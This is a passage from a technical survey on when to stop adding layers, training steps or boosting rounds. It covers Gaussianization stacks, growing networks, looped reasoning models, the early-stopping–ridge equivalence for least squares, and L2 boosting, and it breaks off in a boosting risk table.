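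*RBIG convergence & stopping criteria*, a notebook for a Python package that implements rotation-based iterative Gaussianization (RBIG), describes stopping at a fixed number of layers or using a patience rule. The patience rule stops when the estimated dependence has changed by less than a tolerance for 20 layers in a row. On 4,000 points in two dimensions, it produced 26 layers with a tolerance of 0.01 and 35 layers with a tolerance of 0.00001. The estimate was already down to 0.00026 after 10 layers and had fallen only to 0.00019 after 30.

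The package keeps the layers it adds during the waiting period, so about 20 of the 26 came after progress had stalled. Hold-out stopping would have deleted them. The notebook treats surplus layers as wasted computation, but it measures everything on the same 4,000 points, so it cannot show whether those layers also make the density estimate worse.

### Stopping on validation likelihood

Dai and Seljak put held-out data into the stopping rule. Their density-estimation method, Gaussianizing Iterative Slicing (GIS), adds each layer in four steps:

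1. Search for up to eight perpendicular axes along which the training points look least Gaussian.
2. Estimate the distribution along each axis with a smoothed density, and derive from it the function ψ that would make that axis Gaussian.
3. Mix ψ with the identity, which gets the weight α, so that each point moves only part of the way.
4. Compute the average log density of the validation data, and stop adding layers when it no longer improves.

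Step 4 detects what the 2011 criteria miss, because the validation score stops rising once a layer's estimation error outweighs the negentropy it removes.

The weight α also makes the exact stopping point matter less. In the experiments on tabular data, Dai and Seljak set α to 0.9 or 0.95 for the bulk of the points, so each layer moves them a tenth or a twentieth as far as a full layer would. In the tails, where data are sparse, they used values up to 0.999. According to the calculation for small departures from the Gaussian, a layer with α = 0.95 removes about 10 percent as much negentropy as a full layer and adds only 0.25 percent as much estimation error. Stopping a few such layers late therefore adds little estimation error, which helps when the validation score is noisy.

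Dai and Seljak compared GIS with RBIG and with flows whose layers are trained together by gradient descent. The table shows the average negative log-likelihood on test data, in nats, for two particle-physics data sets (HEPMASS and MINIBOONE) and for small patches of photographs (BSDS300). Lower is better, and values can be negative because a density can exceed 1.

| Method | HEPMASS | MINIBOONE | BSDS300 |
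|---|---|---|---|
| RBIG | 24.59 | 25.41 | −115.96 |
| GIS | 19.00 | 14.26 | −155.75 |
| Gaussianization Flows | 17.59 | 10.32 | −152.82 |
| Neural spline flow | 14.01 | 9.22 | −157.31 |

GIS improves on the older method by 11 nats on MINIBOONE and by 40 on BSDS300. GIS also chooses its axes differently, smooths its marginals and damps its layers, so the gap does not measure the effect of the stopping rule alone. Dai and Seljak report the test score of the stopped stack but do not show how it changes as more layers are added.

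*Gaussianization Flows* uses the same kind of layer but fixes the number of layers and trains their rotations and reshaping functions together. It performs better than GIS on the two physics data sets and worse on the photographs. Early stopping in such a model limits training time instead of the layer count.

The advantage of GIS is clearest on small samples. Dai and Seljak varied the training set from 100 to 100,000 points on five tabular data sets, and stopped every method when its validation likelihood no longer improved. With 100 training points, GIS had the best test score on all five data sets, and one competing flow failed to train on two of them. The stopping rule alone cannot explain the difference, since every method used it. A more likely explanation is that GIS layers can fit little noise. The heavily damped version used α = 0.96 for the bulk of the points, and the limit on the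 search for axes left them almost random.

Heavily damped stacks took longer to build. With 100 points, they took between 7 and 69 seconds, depending on the data set, compared with 0.5 to 7.4 seconds for lightly damped ones. The validation set had only 30 points, so its score must have been noisy. Dai and Seljak averaged the results over five random samples.

### Fixed and truncated stacks

Some users of Gaussianization do not look for a stopping point. Abulkhair and colleagues ran RBIG for 150 layers on three mining data sets, each with two variables and between 6,074 and 33,021 samples. The 2011 experiments needed about 7 PCA layers in two dimensions, although ore grades are harder to reshape than a rotated square. Abulkhair and colleagues also ran projection pursuit for 150 layers, without its own stopping rule, to compare the methods after the same number of steps. They judged the results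 partly by how well simulated values reproduced the histograms of the original samples. This check cannot reveal overfitting, because a closer fit to the samples improves the result.

*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses held-out data to determine when to stop adding layers, but measures something other than density. The method performs concept erasure, which alters the numerical representations that language models produce so that a classifier can no longer recover some attribute, such as a person's gender. It runs a separate Gaussianization for each group but uses the same rotations for all of them. As the layers accumulate, every group approaches the same Gaussian, and the differences that reveal the attribute disappear.

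Saillenfest stopped adding layers when a classifier tested on validation data did no better than always guessing the most common group. This took 70 layers for a set of short biographies, 100 for a set of word representations, and 150 for each of two sets of online posts. The rule finds a depth at which erasure works, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost on other tasks. On the biographies, accuracy at predicting a person's occupation fell from 80.0 to 70.2 percent.

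The analysis in *MUtE* also has a term that works against each layer's progress, but it comes from assigning examples to the wrong group, not from the estimation error E. The method has to guess an example's group before transforming it. When the guess is wrong, it applies a reshaping function made for another group, which adds negentropy. A layer can therefore move a group away from the Gaussian even if every histogram is exact.

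### Other networks that grow layer by layer

The oldest of these methods already used separate data to choose its depth. Alexey Ivakhnenko, a Ukrainian cyberneticist, developed the group method of data handling in the late 1960s. To build a layer, the method takes every pair of inputs u and v and fits

y ≈ a₀ + a₁u + a₂v + a₃u² + a₄v² + a₅uv

to the training data by least squares. It then measures the error of each fitted polynomial on separate data, keeps the best ones and passes their outputs to the next layer as inputs. Growth stops when the lowest error in a new layer is no lower than in the layer before. The final model is the best polynomial of that earlier layer, together with the units that feed it.

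Each unit has only six coefficients, but the stack soon becomes very flexible. Ten inputs give 45 pairs in the first layer. The polynomial's degree can double with each layer, so it can reach 256 after eight layers, the depth of a network in Ivakhnenko's 1971 paper *Polynomial Theory of Complex Systems*.

The stopping rule amounts to hold-out stopping with a patience of 1, so a single layer that does poorly by chance can end the growth too soon. The method also uses the held-out data to select the units within each layer, so the lowest error among 45 candidates is biased downward. Ivakhnenko supported the rule mainly with worked modelling examples. A controlled test would compare the stopped networks with deeper ones on a third set of data.

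Cascade-correlation, which Fahlman and Lebiere introduced in 1990, adds one hidden unit at a time. It starts with the inputs connected directly to the outputs and trains those connections until the error stops improving. It then trains a pool of candidate units, each connected to all the inputs and existing hidden units. Training makes each candidate's output vary as closely as possible with the remaining errors, much as boosting fits each new term to the errors of earlier terms. The algorithm adds the best candidate to the network, freezes its incoming weights, and retrains the output connections. Each new unit forms its own layer because it receives the outputs of all the earlier ones.

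In the original version, growth ends when the training error is small enough. Fahlman and Lebiere tested it on 194 points from two interlocking spirals, with the task of classifying each point by spiral. All 100 runs succeeded, using 12 to 19 hidden units, with an average of 15.2. None of the points were mislabeled, so it made sense to fit them all. With noisy data, the same rule would keep adding units to fit the noise.

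Prechelt, who also wrote the 1998 guide to early stopping, compared six methods of this family on 42 data sets in *Investigation of the CasCor Family of Learning Algorithms* (1997). On these problems, networks did slightly better when new units were not connected to earlier ones, so that the networks grew in width rather than depth. Choosing among the candidate units by validation error, as Ivakhnenko's method does, helped on a few tasks but not on most.

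Zhou and Feng's 2017 paper *Deep Forest* applies the same idea to decision trees. Each layer contains four forests of 500 trees. Each forest estimates a probability for every class, and the next layer receives these probabilities together with the original inputs, so with three classes the four forests add 12 inputs. A forest's predictions on its own training examples would be far too confident, so Zhou and Feng compute each example's probabilities from trees that did not train on it. They grow the stack on 80 percent of the training data and check its accuracy on the other 20 percent after each layer. When a new layer brings no significant gain, they stop and retrain a stack of the chosen depth on all the training data.

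Their deep forest correctly classified 99.26 percent of a standard set of handwritten digits, against 99.05 percent for LeNet-5, an early convolutional network. This is evidence that the finished model works, but it does not show how much the stopping rule contributed. Arnould, Boyer and Scornet found in *Analyzing the Tree-Layer Structure of Deep Forests* (2021) that shallower networks of trees can generally replace the deep ones. If a few layers provide most of the accuracy, a rule that stops early saves computation, and missing the best depth may reduce accuracy only slightly.

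### Networks that reuse one block

Looped and recursive networks apply the same block of layers many times, feeding its output back in. Extra passes take more computation but add no weights. The Tiny Recursive Model, which *Less is More* (2025) introduced, has only two layers. One step of its reasoning applies them 21 times, and the usual limit is 16 steps, so a single puzzle can take 336 applications. According to *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026), the model has 5 million parameters and solves 87.4 percent of a set of hard Sudoku puzzles. A version with four layers, and so more weights, made fewer passes and solved only 79.5 percent, a drop that *Less is More* attributes to overfitting.

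Running a trained model for more passes than it had in training can also lower its accuracy. Researchers call this overthinking. It differs from overfitting because the weights are fixed after training, so extra passes cannot fit the training data more closely. But the hidden state, the set of numbers that the block updates on each pass, keeps changing and can drift into regions that never occurred in training. Testing the model on its training examples would help separate the two problems, because overfitting lowers accuracy only on new examples, while drift should also lower it on training examples.

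*Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* (2026) trained looped versions of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with a loss that scored only the answer at the last training pass. On test inputs, the models were 100 percent correct at that pass but only 22.3 percent correct at pass 64. Overfitting cannot be the cause of this drop, because the models generalized perfectly before the extra passes. Two other training objectives produced models that kept their answers well.

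Extra passes make some looped language models less accurate, but not all. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) ran two models for six passes after training with four. Accuracy fell over the two extra passes, and looping changed more first guesses from right to wrong than from wrong to right. In the larger model, which has 2.6 billion parameters, the loss was 22 percent higher after the last pass than after the first. Another model, Huginn, improved from 45.4 to 62.0 percent accuracy, made nearly all of that gain by the tenth pass, and never got worse afterward.

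Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rectifying Latent Dynamics inside Looped Transformers*, report that the performance of a looped model with standard fine-tuning dropped 77.2 percent on a set of school mathematics problems when it ran past its training depth. Adding a small module that limits the size of each update and smooths its direction reduced the drop to 0.8 percent. *Loopback Transformer* (2026) changes how each pass combines its result with earlier ones. With up to twice the trained number of passes, the modified model's error still rose, but less than that of an ordinary loop.

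Much seems to depend on whether the hidden state settles. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) finds that models whose state reaches a fixed point, where another pass leaves it unchanged, keep processing in the same way at pass counts not used in training. Models that do not settle drift away from their trained behaviour, and the paper links this drift to the loss of accuracy. Stable answers are also possible without settling. *Invariant-Measure Reasoners* (2026) observes that the state often stays within a limited region without coming to rest, and bases the prediction on the long-run distribution of states instead of the last state.

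Extra passes can also keep helping for thousands of steps. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, trace overthinking to noisy updates that overwrite correct intermediate results. Their 7-million-parameter model keeps a running summary of its earlier states, and on the hard Sudoku puzzles it was still improving after 20,000 steps, reaching 97.9 percent. *When Recursive Models Finish Computing* (2026) ran two recursive models for 512 steps instead of their usual 16, and they solved some problems only after step 16.

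A stopping rule for these models has to determine when an answer is finished, which is a different task from limiting capacity. The Tiny Recursive Model trains an extra output to estimate whether its current answer is correct, and training moves on to new examples when that estimate is high enough. Stopping when the state stops changing is less reliable. *Input-Conditioned Search for Efficient Test-Time Scaling of Recursive Reasoners* (2026) shows that the state can nearly stop changing while the answer is still wrong, and can still be changing when a correct answer appears.

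Stopping each part of the answer as soon as it looks ready can also fail, because other parts may still depend on it. *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse* tested this on a network that solves mazes pixel by pixel. Freezing each pixel when its answer first appeared solved none of the 32 test mazes, while freezing it four passes later solved all of them.

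## Exact results for gradient descent on linear models

When gradient descent fits a linear model, taking one more training step is the same calculation as adding one more layer. The model can also be solved, which gives a formula for its expected error at every moment of training.

### Training steps as identical layers

A linear model predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of features. Write X for the table of features, with one row for each of n training examples, y for the outcomes and β for the coefficients. Least squares looks for the β that minimizes

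(1/2n) ‖y − Xβ‖²

where the double bars denote the length of a vector. Gradient descent with learning rate ε starts from β = 0 and repeats the update

new β = β + (ε/n) Xᵀ(y − Xβ)

Multiplying out the bracket gives

new β = Aβ + b, with A = I − (ε/n) XᵀX and b = (ε/n) Xᵀy

For a linear model with squared loss, each gradient descent step is a neural network layer with no activation function. It multiplies the coefficients by a weight matrix A and adds a bias b. With a fixed step size, t steps form a stack of t layers with the same A and b. The stack's input is the initial coefficients, and its output is the trained coefficients. Stopping after step 40 gives the same model as keeping only the first 40 layers.

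Every pass here improves the fit, unlike the extra passes of the looped networks in the previous section, because A and b come from the training data.

These layers also do not estimate anything new, unlike the layers of iterated Gaussianization. The noise in the outcomes enters through b, which is the same in every layer, and the number of layers determines how much of that noise reaches the coefficients. The error on new data can therefore rise only as far as the error of the complete least-squares fit, however many layers there are.

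### The spectral filter

The matrix XᵀX/n describes how the features vary together. Its eigenvectors give perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue s of each direction is the average squared value of the data along it. In these coordinates A is diagonal, so gradient descent changes each coefficient independently of the others.

Take one direction, and write c for its coefficient and ĉ for the value that complete least squares would give it. In gradient flow, the coefficient obeys

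dc/dt = s(ĉ − c), starting from c = 0

The remaining gap ĉ − c shrinks at a rate proportional to its own size, so after time t it is e^(−ts) ĉ. Therefore

c(t) = (1 − e^(−ts)) ĉ

Training time acts as a filter that keeps the coefficients of directions with large s almost whole and shrinks those of directions with small s. The filter factors add up to the effective degrees of freedom given earlier, where s is the speed at which gradient descent learns each direction.

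After k steps of size ε, the factor for gradient descent is 1 − (1 − εs)ᵏ, with t = kε. For s = 1 and ε = 0.1, ten steps give 0.651, against 0.632 for gradient flow at t = 1. The two agree more closely as ε shrinks. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) bounds the gap by a quantity that is proportional to ε and grows exponentially with training time. The bound is loose for long runs, because both methods converge to the same least-squares solution when the learning rate is below 1/s for the largest s.

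Ridge regression limits the coefficients with a penalty instead of a time limit. It minimizes

(1/n) ‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖²

and multiplies each least-squares coefficient by s/(s + λ). Setting λ = 1/t turns this factor into ts/(1 + ts), which depends on the same product ts as the gradient-flow factor.

| ts | Gradient flow, 1 − e^(−ts) | Ridge with λ = 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.095 | 0.091 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.500 |
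| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.909 |

The two filter factors nearly agree in weak directions, where both are close to ts. They differ most in the middle of the range. In strong directions, ridge still shrinks a coefficient by 9 percent when gradient flow has fitted it almost completely. No other choice of λ makes the two filters equal in every direction.

Ali and colleagues also derived the penalty that reproduces the gradient flow solution exactly. Its strength is s/(e^(ts) − 1) in each direction, instead of a common λ. At t = 1 this is 0.95 for s = 0.1, 0.58 for s = 1 and 0.0005 for s = 10, whereas the corresponding ridge penalty is 1 in all three. Early stopping is thus equivalent to a ridge penalty that is weaker in the directions where the data are more informative.

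### The best stopping time in two directions

The filter makes it possible to calculate the best stopping time. Let c* be the true coefficient in a direction and v the variance of its complete least-squares estimate. Stopping at time t leaves a bias of e^(−ts) c* and scales the random part of the estimate by 1 − e^(−ts), so the expected squared error, or risk, is

risk = c*² e^(−2ts) + v (1 − e^(−ts))²

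As t grows, the bias term falls from c*² to zero and the variance term rises from zero to v. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time:

t* = (1/s) ln(1 + c*²/v)

In a hypothetical direction with s = 1, c* = 1 and v = 0.25, the best stopping time is ln 5, about 1.61, when the coefficient has moved 80 percent of the way to its least-squares value. The risk is then 0.20, with 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance. Complete training gives a risk of 0.25, so stopping early reduces it by only a fifth.

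Early stopping reduces risk much more when the model also has a weak direction. The variance of a least-squares coefficient is σ²/(ns), where σ² is the variance of the noise in the outcomes, so a direction with s = 0.1 has ten times the variance of the first direction, or 2.5. Suppose its true coefficient is 0.1. At t = 1.61, gradient descent has moved the coefficient 15 percent of the way to its least-squares value, and its risk is about 0.06. The total risk over both directions is 0.26. Complete training gives 0.25 + 2.5 = 2.75, more than ten times as much.

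In this example, gradient descent needs no information about which direction carries the signal. One stopping time works for both directions because the strong one is nearly fitted when the weak one has barely begun to be. The best stopping time for the weak direction alone would be t = 0.04. Total risk is lowest, at 0.251, when t is about 1.3, so the exact stopping time matters little here.

The example depends on the signal lying in the strong direction. If the true coefficient in the weak direction were 1 instead of 0.1, the best total risk would rise to 0.94. Ridge regression relies on the same assumption about the data, because it also shrinks weak directions most.

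These risks measure errors in the coefficients. An error in a direction with eigenvalue s affects predictions only in proportion to s. Measured by prediction error, the risk in the original example is 0.21 at t = 1.61 and 0.50 after complete training. Early stopping still reduces the risk, but by a factor of about two and a half instead of ten.

### Landweber's iteration and effective machine size

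Applied mathematicians used this procedure before machine learning researchers did. *An iteration formula for Fredholm integral equations of the first kind* (Landweber, 1951) estimates an unknown function f from a known function g that is a smoothed version of f, and applies the method to the flow of a fluid around elongated bodies. Each step of the iteration, which is gradient descent on a least-squares loss, computes the g that the current guess at f would produce and uses the difference from the actual g to correct the guess.

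Early stopping is useful in such inverse problems because smoothing almost erases fine detail. In the notation above, fine details are directions with very small s. Recovering them completely means dividing by s, which magnifies measurement error. Otto Strand analyzed the convergence of a generalization of the iteration in *Theory and Methods Related to the Singular-Function Expansion and Landweber's Iteration* (1974). Ali and his co-authors cite it as an early source for stopping the iteration before it converges, and date the same idea in neural networks to a 1989 paper by Morgan and Bourlard.

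In 1993, Wang, Venkatesh and Judd, in *Optimal Stopping and Effective Machine Complexity in Learning*, connected training time with the size of a model. They studied networks whose hidden units are fixed and whose output weights gradient descent trains, which makes them linear in the trained weights. For a network with d such weights they defined the effective size after t steps as

d(t) = Σᵢ [1 − (1 − εsᵢ)ᵗ]²

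The effective size d(t) grows from zero to d, the VC dimension of these networks. Apart from smaller terms, the expected error on new data is the sum of the irreducible noise, a fitting error that falls during training, and a variance term, (σ²/n) · d(t). In the example, σ²/n is 0.25 and the effective size at t = 1.61 is 0.64 + 0.02 = 0.66 out of a possible 2, so the variance term is 0.25 × 0.66, or about 0.17. After complete training, the effective size is 2 and the variance term is 0.50.

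Wang and colleagues divided training into three phases:

1. At first the fitting error is much larger than the complexity error, and the error on new data falls.
2. Once the fitting error has shrunk to the order of 1/n, the two compete, and the best stopping time lies in this phase.
3. Afterwards the complexity error dominates, and the error on new data rises toward its final value.

They proved that the best stopping time grows in proportion to the log of the sample size. The formula for t* gives the same growth because v falls as 1/n. In the strong direction of the example, ten times as much data moves the best time from 1.6 to 3.7, and a hundred times as much moves it to 6.0. The best number of steps therefore changes slowly as data accumulate, while the gain from stopping shrinks much faster.

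Their analysis also gives a way to choose the stopping time without validation data: minimize the training error plus a penalty of

(2σ²/n) Σᵢ [1 − (1 − εsᵢ)ᵗ]

The bracket is not squared here because the sum measures how closely the fitted values follow the noise in the training outcomes. Following that noise makes the training error look too low. At the end of training the sum equals d, and the rule becomes the Akaike information criterion, which can also limit the number of layers in a Gaussianization stack. Using the rule requires an estimate of σ². The theorems on data-driven stopping times in the next section require less.

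Two papers in 1995 compared early stopping with explicit penalties. One of them, Bishop's *Regularization and Complexity Control in Feed-forward Networks*, approximated a network's error near its minimum by a quadratic function. Under this approximation, t steps of training from zero at learning rate ε bring the weight along a direction of curvature s to 1 − (1 − εs)ᵗ times its value at the minimum. Bishop concluded that 1/(εt) plays the role of the penalty coefficient λ, and that the effective number of parameters grows as training continues.

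Sjoberg and Ljung (1995), in *Overtraining, Regularization and Searching for a Minimum, with Application to Neural Networks*, reported a similar result for parameter estimation in general, that stopping minimization early has nearly the same properties as adding a penalty. They also warned that hold-out stopping can produce an unregularized fit to the training and validation data combined if the user relies on the validation data extensively.

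### The risk of gradient flow compared with ridge

These papers established a resemblance between the two methods without showing how much the remaining difference could cost. Ali and colleagues settled this for least squares. They assumed that the outcomes are a linear function of the features plus uncorrelated noise of constant variance. They made no assumption about the features, and the number of features may exceed the number of examples. Their theorem compares the risk in the coefficients at every time t and for every true β:

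risk of gradient flow at t ≤ 1.6862 × risk of ridge at λ = 1/t

The proof treats each direction separately and uses two facts about x = ts. The bias factor e^(−x) is never larger than the ridge bias factor 1/(1 + x). The fitted factor 1 − e^(−x) is at most 1.2985 times the ridge factor x/(1 + x), with the maximum near x = 1.8. Variance depends on the square of the fitted factor, and 1.2985² is 1.6862. Gradient flow therefore never has more bias than the matching ridge fit, but it may have up to 69 percent more variance.

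The same bound holds for predictions at the training inputs. For predictions at new inputs, Ali and his co-authors proved it only on average over true coefficient vectors β drawn from a distribution with no preferred direction. They wrote that they did not know whether it holds for every fixed β.

A user would tune λ and t separately instead of setting λ = 1/t. Under the same averaging, the risk of gradient flow at its best t is between 1 and 1.2147 times the risk of ridge at its best λ. The ratio cannot be below 1 when the coefficients and noise are Gaussian and no direction is preferred, because ridge is then the optimal estimator. The risks depend only on variances, so the same bound holds for other distributions with those variances.

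In a simulation with 500 examples and 1,000 features, the ratio of the two minimum risks was 1.0036. The largest ratio along the path was 1.22 when λ was 1/t, but only 1.005 when comparing solutions of equal length. The theorem does not explain why the ratio stays so close to 1 in the equal-length comparison.

Momentum, which carries part of each update over into the next, brings the two methods closer. Wang, Zhou and Fu (2022), in *The Implicit Regularization of Momentum Gradient Descent with Early Stopping*, matched the time to the penalty by t = √(2/λ) and lowered the general constant from 1.69 to 1.54. With both methods tuned, the ratio was at most 1.035. Because of the square root, momentum also loosens the implicit penalty faster, reaching a penalty of 0.01 at a time of about 14, compared with 100 for plain gradient flow.

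### When one method beats the other

The average over directions hides cases in which the choice of method matters. The two-direction example shows both possibilities. The table gives the lowest coefficient risk each method can reach when both directions share a single setting, t or λ.

| True coefficients (strong, weak) | Best stopped gradient flow | Best ridge | Complete training |
|---|---|---|---|
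| 1 and 0.1 | 0.251 | 0.296 | 2.75 |
| 1 and 1 | 0.945 | 0.914 | 2.75 |

With equal coefficients, λ = 0.25 is the ideal penalty in both directions, so ridge has slightly lower risk than early stopping alone. Adding early stopping to ridge with this penalty doesn't help, because gradient flow on the penalized loss moves each coefficient from zero toward its ideal value without overshooting, and the risk falls throughout training.

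*Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent* (2025) reports the same advantage in a setting where ridge is provably the best benchmark. Gradient descent run for a long time with the optimal penalty is nearly statistically efficient in that setting, while optimally stopped gradient descent without a penalty is not.

When the coefficient in the weak direction is small, gradient flow does better than ridge because it can fit the strong direction almost completely while barely fitting the weak one. A ridge penalty large enough to suppress the weak direction also shrinks the strong one.

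Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) proved in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* that, for every linear regression problem in the class they studied, some stopping time gives gradient descent an excess risk at most a constant times that of ridge at any λ. Excess risk is the prediction error on new data beyond that of the best possible coefficients, and the constant does not depend on the number of features or examples. They also proved that for some of these problems, ridge's excess risk falls more slowly than gradient descent's as the number of examples n grows, at every λ, so gradient descent's advantage grows without limit.

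The reason is that the ridge factor approaches 1 slowly in strong directions. Suppose the eigenvalues fall as 1, 2⁻ᵃ, 3⁻ᵃ and so on, and let r measure how concentrated the true coefficients are in the strong directions. Gradient descent reaches a risk of order n to the power −2ar/(1 + 2ar), which is the best rate any method can guarantee. Ridge matches this rate only up to r = 1, and further concentration does not improve its rate, an effect known as saturation. For a = 2 and r = 3, the exponents are −0.92 for gradient descent and −0.80 for ridge. With a million examples and equal constants, the risk of ridge is about 5 times higher.

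This result extends the earlier theorem to new inputs and to coefficients with preferred directions, but it requires stronger assumptions. The true relationship must be linear, the features must be independent with light tails after rescaling, and the signal must not be too strong relative to the noise. The constant may also be greater than 1.69, and Wu and colleagues compare only rates. A user with one data set and a tuned λ might therefore find either method modestly better.

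The same paper contains a case where no stopping time works well. All the signal lies in one direction with eigenvalue n^(−0.9), and there are at least n² other directions with extremely small eigenvalues. Together these other directions let the model fit any training outcomes, but they also act on the signal direction like a ridge penalty of about 1/n. With a million examples, gradient descent leaves roughly a fifth of the signal coefficient unfitted even after unlimited training, and stopping earlier leaves more.

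In this case, the excess risk of gradient descent falls no faster than n^(−0.2). One-pass stochastic gradient descent, which updates the coefficients after each example and uses each example once, reaches (log n)/n. This gap requires many very weak directions. When the eigenvalues fall off quickly and smoothly, as in a power law, the excess risk of gradient descent is at most a constant factor larger than that of the one-pass method.

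### Inequalities for other convex losses

The spectral filter exists only for a quadratic loss. Logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a class, and Poisson regression, which predicts counts, have convex losses with no such exact solution. In *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization Algorithms with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis*, Paik, Zhou and colleagues (2025) obtained a weaker link to penalties that covers any smooth convex loss f. Let θ₀ be the starting weights, θ the weights after time t (the number of steps times the learning rate) and z any other weights. If the learning rate is small enough, then

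f(θ) − f(z) ≤ (1/2t) (‖θ₀ − z‖² − ‖θ − z‖²)

The argument has three steps:

1. Compute how much one gradient step changes the squared distance to z.
2. Use convexity, and the fact that each step lowers the loss, to show that the squared distance falls by at least 2ε times the amount by which the new loss exceeds f(z).
3. Add up these changes over the run. The distances in between cancel, and the final loss is the lowest, so it can replace the loss at every earlier step.

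A short rearrangement turns the inequality into a statement about penalties:

f(θ) + (1/4t) ‖θ − θ₀‖² ≤ min over z of [f(z) + (1/t) ‖z − θ₀‖²]

The penalized loss of the stopped weights at strength 1/(4t) is thus no greater than the minimum penalized loss at strength 1/t. As in least squares, λ is paired with 1/t, though here only up to a factor of four. Wu and colleagues also cite a result that, for every smooth convex loss, the lengths of the gradient-descent and ridge solutions differ by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and the angle between them is at most 45 degrees.

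Paik and colleagues use their inequality to bound the excess risk of stopped gradient descent by a quantity of order √(d/n), apart from logarithms, where d is the number of weights and n is the number of examples. Ridge has the same bound. The bound is general but less precise than results for specific models. For ordinary linear regression whose assumptions hold, the excess risk of an unregularized fit is known to be of order d/n. With 10 weights and 10,000 examples, √(d/n) is 0.032 and d/n is 0.001. The bounds show that early stopping is about as safe as a ridge penalty across these models, but not that either improves on complete training.

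### Estimating the implicit penalty from trained weights

The loss of a deep network is not convex, so neither the filter nor these inequalities apply. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, try to measure the implicit penalty instead of deriving it. Their method, gradient matching, treats the trained weights as the exact minimum of the training loss plus an unknown penalty, where the gradients of the loss and the penalty cancel. The gradient of the loss is easy to compute, so the user chooses a family of penalties and finds the one whose gradient comes closest to cancelling it.

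The method for estimating the penalty was checked on least squares, where the exact penalty is known. With 1,000 examples, 10 features and 500 training steps, the penalty is a symmetric 10 × 10 matrix with 55 independent entries. One trained model supplies only 10 equations, so ten models were trained on separate samples, and the estimate then matched the theoretical matrix. When the penalty had a single strength for all weights, its strength shrank toward zero during training, as the theory predicts.

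They also fitted a diagonal penalty to one trained model. The fitted penalty differed from the theoretical matrix, but retraining with it reproduced the early-stopped weights. That agreement is weak evidence about the true penalty, because ten free strengths can normally satisfy ten equations exactly, and quite different penalties can lead to the same minimum.

The experiment on networks tested dropout, which switches off random units during training, rather than early stopping. Rudoler and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits and looked for the ridge penalty that best matched dropout's effect. The best-fitting penalty accounted for only a small part of the loss gradient. When they replaced dropout with this penalty and retrained, the networks did not recover their original test performance. The method can therefore show when a ridge penalty describes a network poorly, but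 they did not test whether such a penalty describes early stopping in deep networks well.

### Other starting points and nonlinear models

The comparison with ridge assumes that training starts from zero. From another starting value c₀, the coefficient in a direction is

c(t) = (1 − e^(−ts)) ĉ + e^(−ts) c₀

When training starts from nonzero weights, early stopping pulls the model toward those weights, whereas ordinary ridge pulls it toward zero. In the example, if the coefficient in the weak direction starts at 1 and its true value is 0.1, its risk at t = 1.61 is 0.64, ten times the value from a start at zero. But weights already trained on a similar task could be a much better start than zero, and stopping early would then preserve what those weights contain.

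A linear model with more features than examples always has directions with s = 0, and gradient descent never changes the starting value in them. Ridge sets the coefficients in these directions to zero, but gradient descent from random weights keeps the random values. Paik and colleagues show that gradient descent on such a model converges to the solution nearest to its starting point. A ridge penalty on the distance from the starting point, instead of the distance from zero, restores the equivalence.

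Nonlinear models break it in a way that no change of reference point repairs, because the speeds themselves change during training. A model with two weights u and w shows this. Let the coefficient be their product, c = uw, as in a two-layer network with one unit per layer, and start both weights at the same small positive value. Each weight's gradient is then proportional to the other weight, and the coefficient obeys

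dc/dt = 2sc(ĉ − c)

The extra factor c makes learning slow while the coefficient is small. For example, two directions with s = 1, one with ĉ = 1 and the other with ĉ = 0.1, would both reach half their final values at t = 0.69 in the linear model started from zero. In the two-layer model started at c = 0.01, the direction with ĉ = 1 reaches half its final value at t = 2.3 and the other at t = 11.

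Stopping at time 5 would therefore keep almost all of the larger coefficient and little of the smaller one, even though the features vary equally in both directions. A ridge penalty on c would shrink both by the same proportion. Early stopping is better than ridge here if small least-squares coefficients are mostly noise, but worse if they are real effects.

Bishop's quadratic approximation applies to a network only near a minimum, where the speeds are nearly constant. Far from the minimum, the solution depends on the path training takes, which depends on the random initial weights and the algorithm's settings. Bishop called early stopping "largely ad-hoc" for this reason and recommended explicit penalties for most applications. He also pointed out that a penalty can have separate strengths for different groups of weights, whereas a stopping time is a single number for the whole network.

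## Theorems on stopping for boosting and kernel methods

Boosting adds a term to the model at every round, so stopping early limits the number of terms. Its simplest form applies the same spectral filter as gradient descent on a linear model, which lets theorists prove when to stop.

### Boosting with squared error

Bühlmann and Yu (2002), in *Boosting with the L2-Loss*, analyzed a version called L2Boost, which predicts a number:

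1. Start from a prediction of zero, so that the residuals (observed outcomes minus predictions) equal the outcomes.
2. Fit a simple model, the weak learner, to the residuals.
3. Add a fraction ν of this fit to the model.
4. Recompute the residuals and return to step 2.

Their exact results cover learners whose fitted values are a fixed matrix S times the outcomes, such as the smoothing spline, a curve fitted under a penalty on its roughness. If S is symmetric and ν = 1, the first fit captures a share λ of the outcomes along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ and leaves 1 − λ in the residuals. The next fit captures a share λ of what is left, so after M fits the model contains a share 1 − (1 − λ)ᴹ. This is the gradient descent filter with λ in place of εs. A smaller fraction ν replaces λ by νλ.

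As with gradient flow, the expected squared error in a direction is squared bias plus variance. If μ² is the squared size of the true signal there and σ² is the noise variance, it equals

μ² (1 − λ)²ᴹ + σ² [1 − (1 − λ)ᴹ]²

In an invented example, σ² = 1, one direction has λ = 0.5 and μ² = 9, and another has λ = 0.05 and μ² = 0.25. The table shows the sum of the errors in the two directions.

| Fits | Squared bias | Variance | Total |
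|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.48 | 0.25 | 2.73 |
| 3 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| 50 | 0.001 | 1.85 | 1.85 |
| unlimited | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

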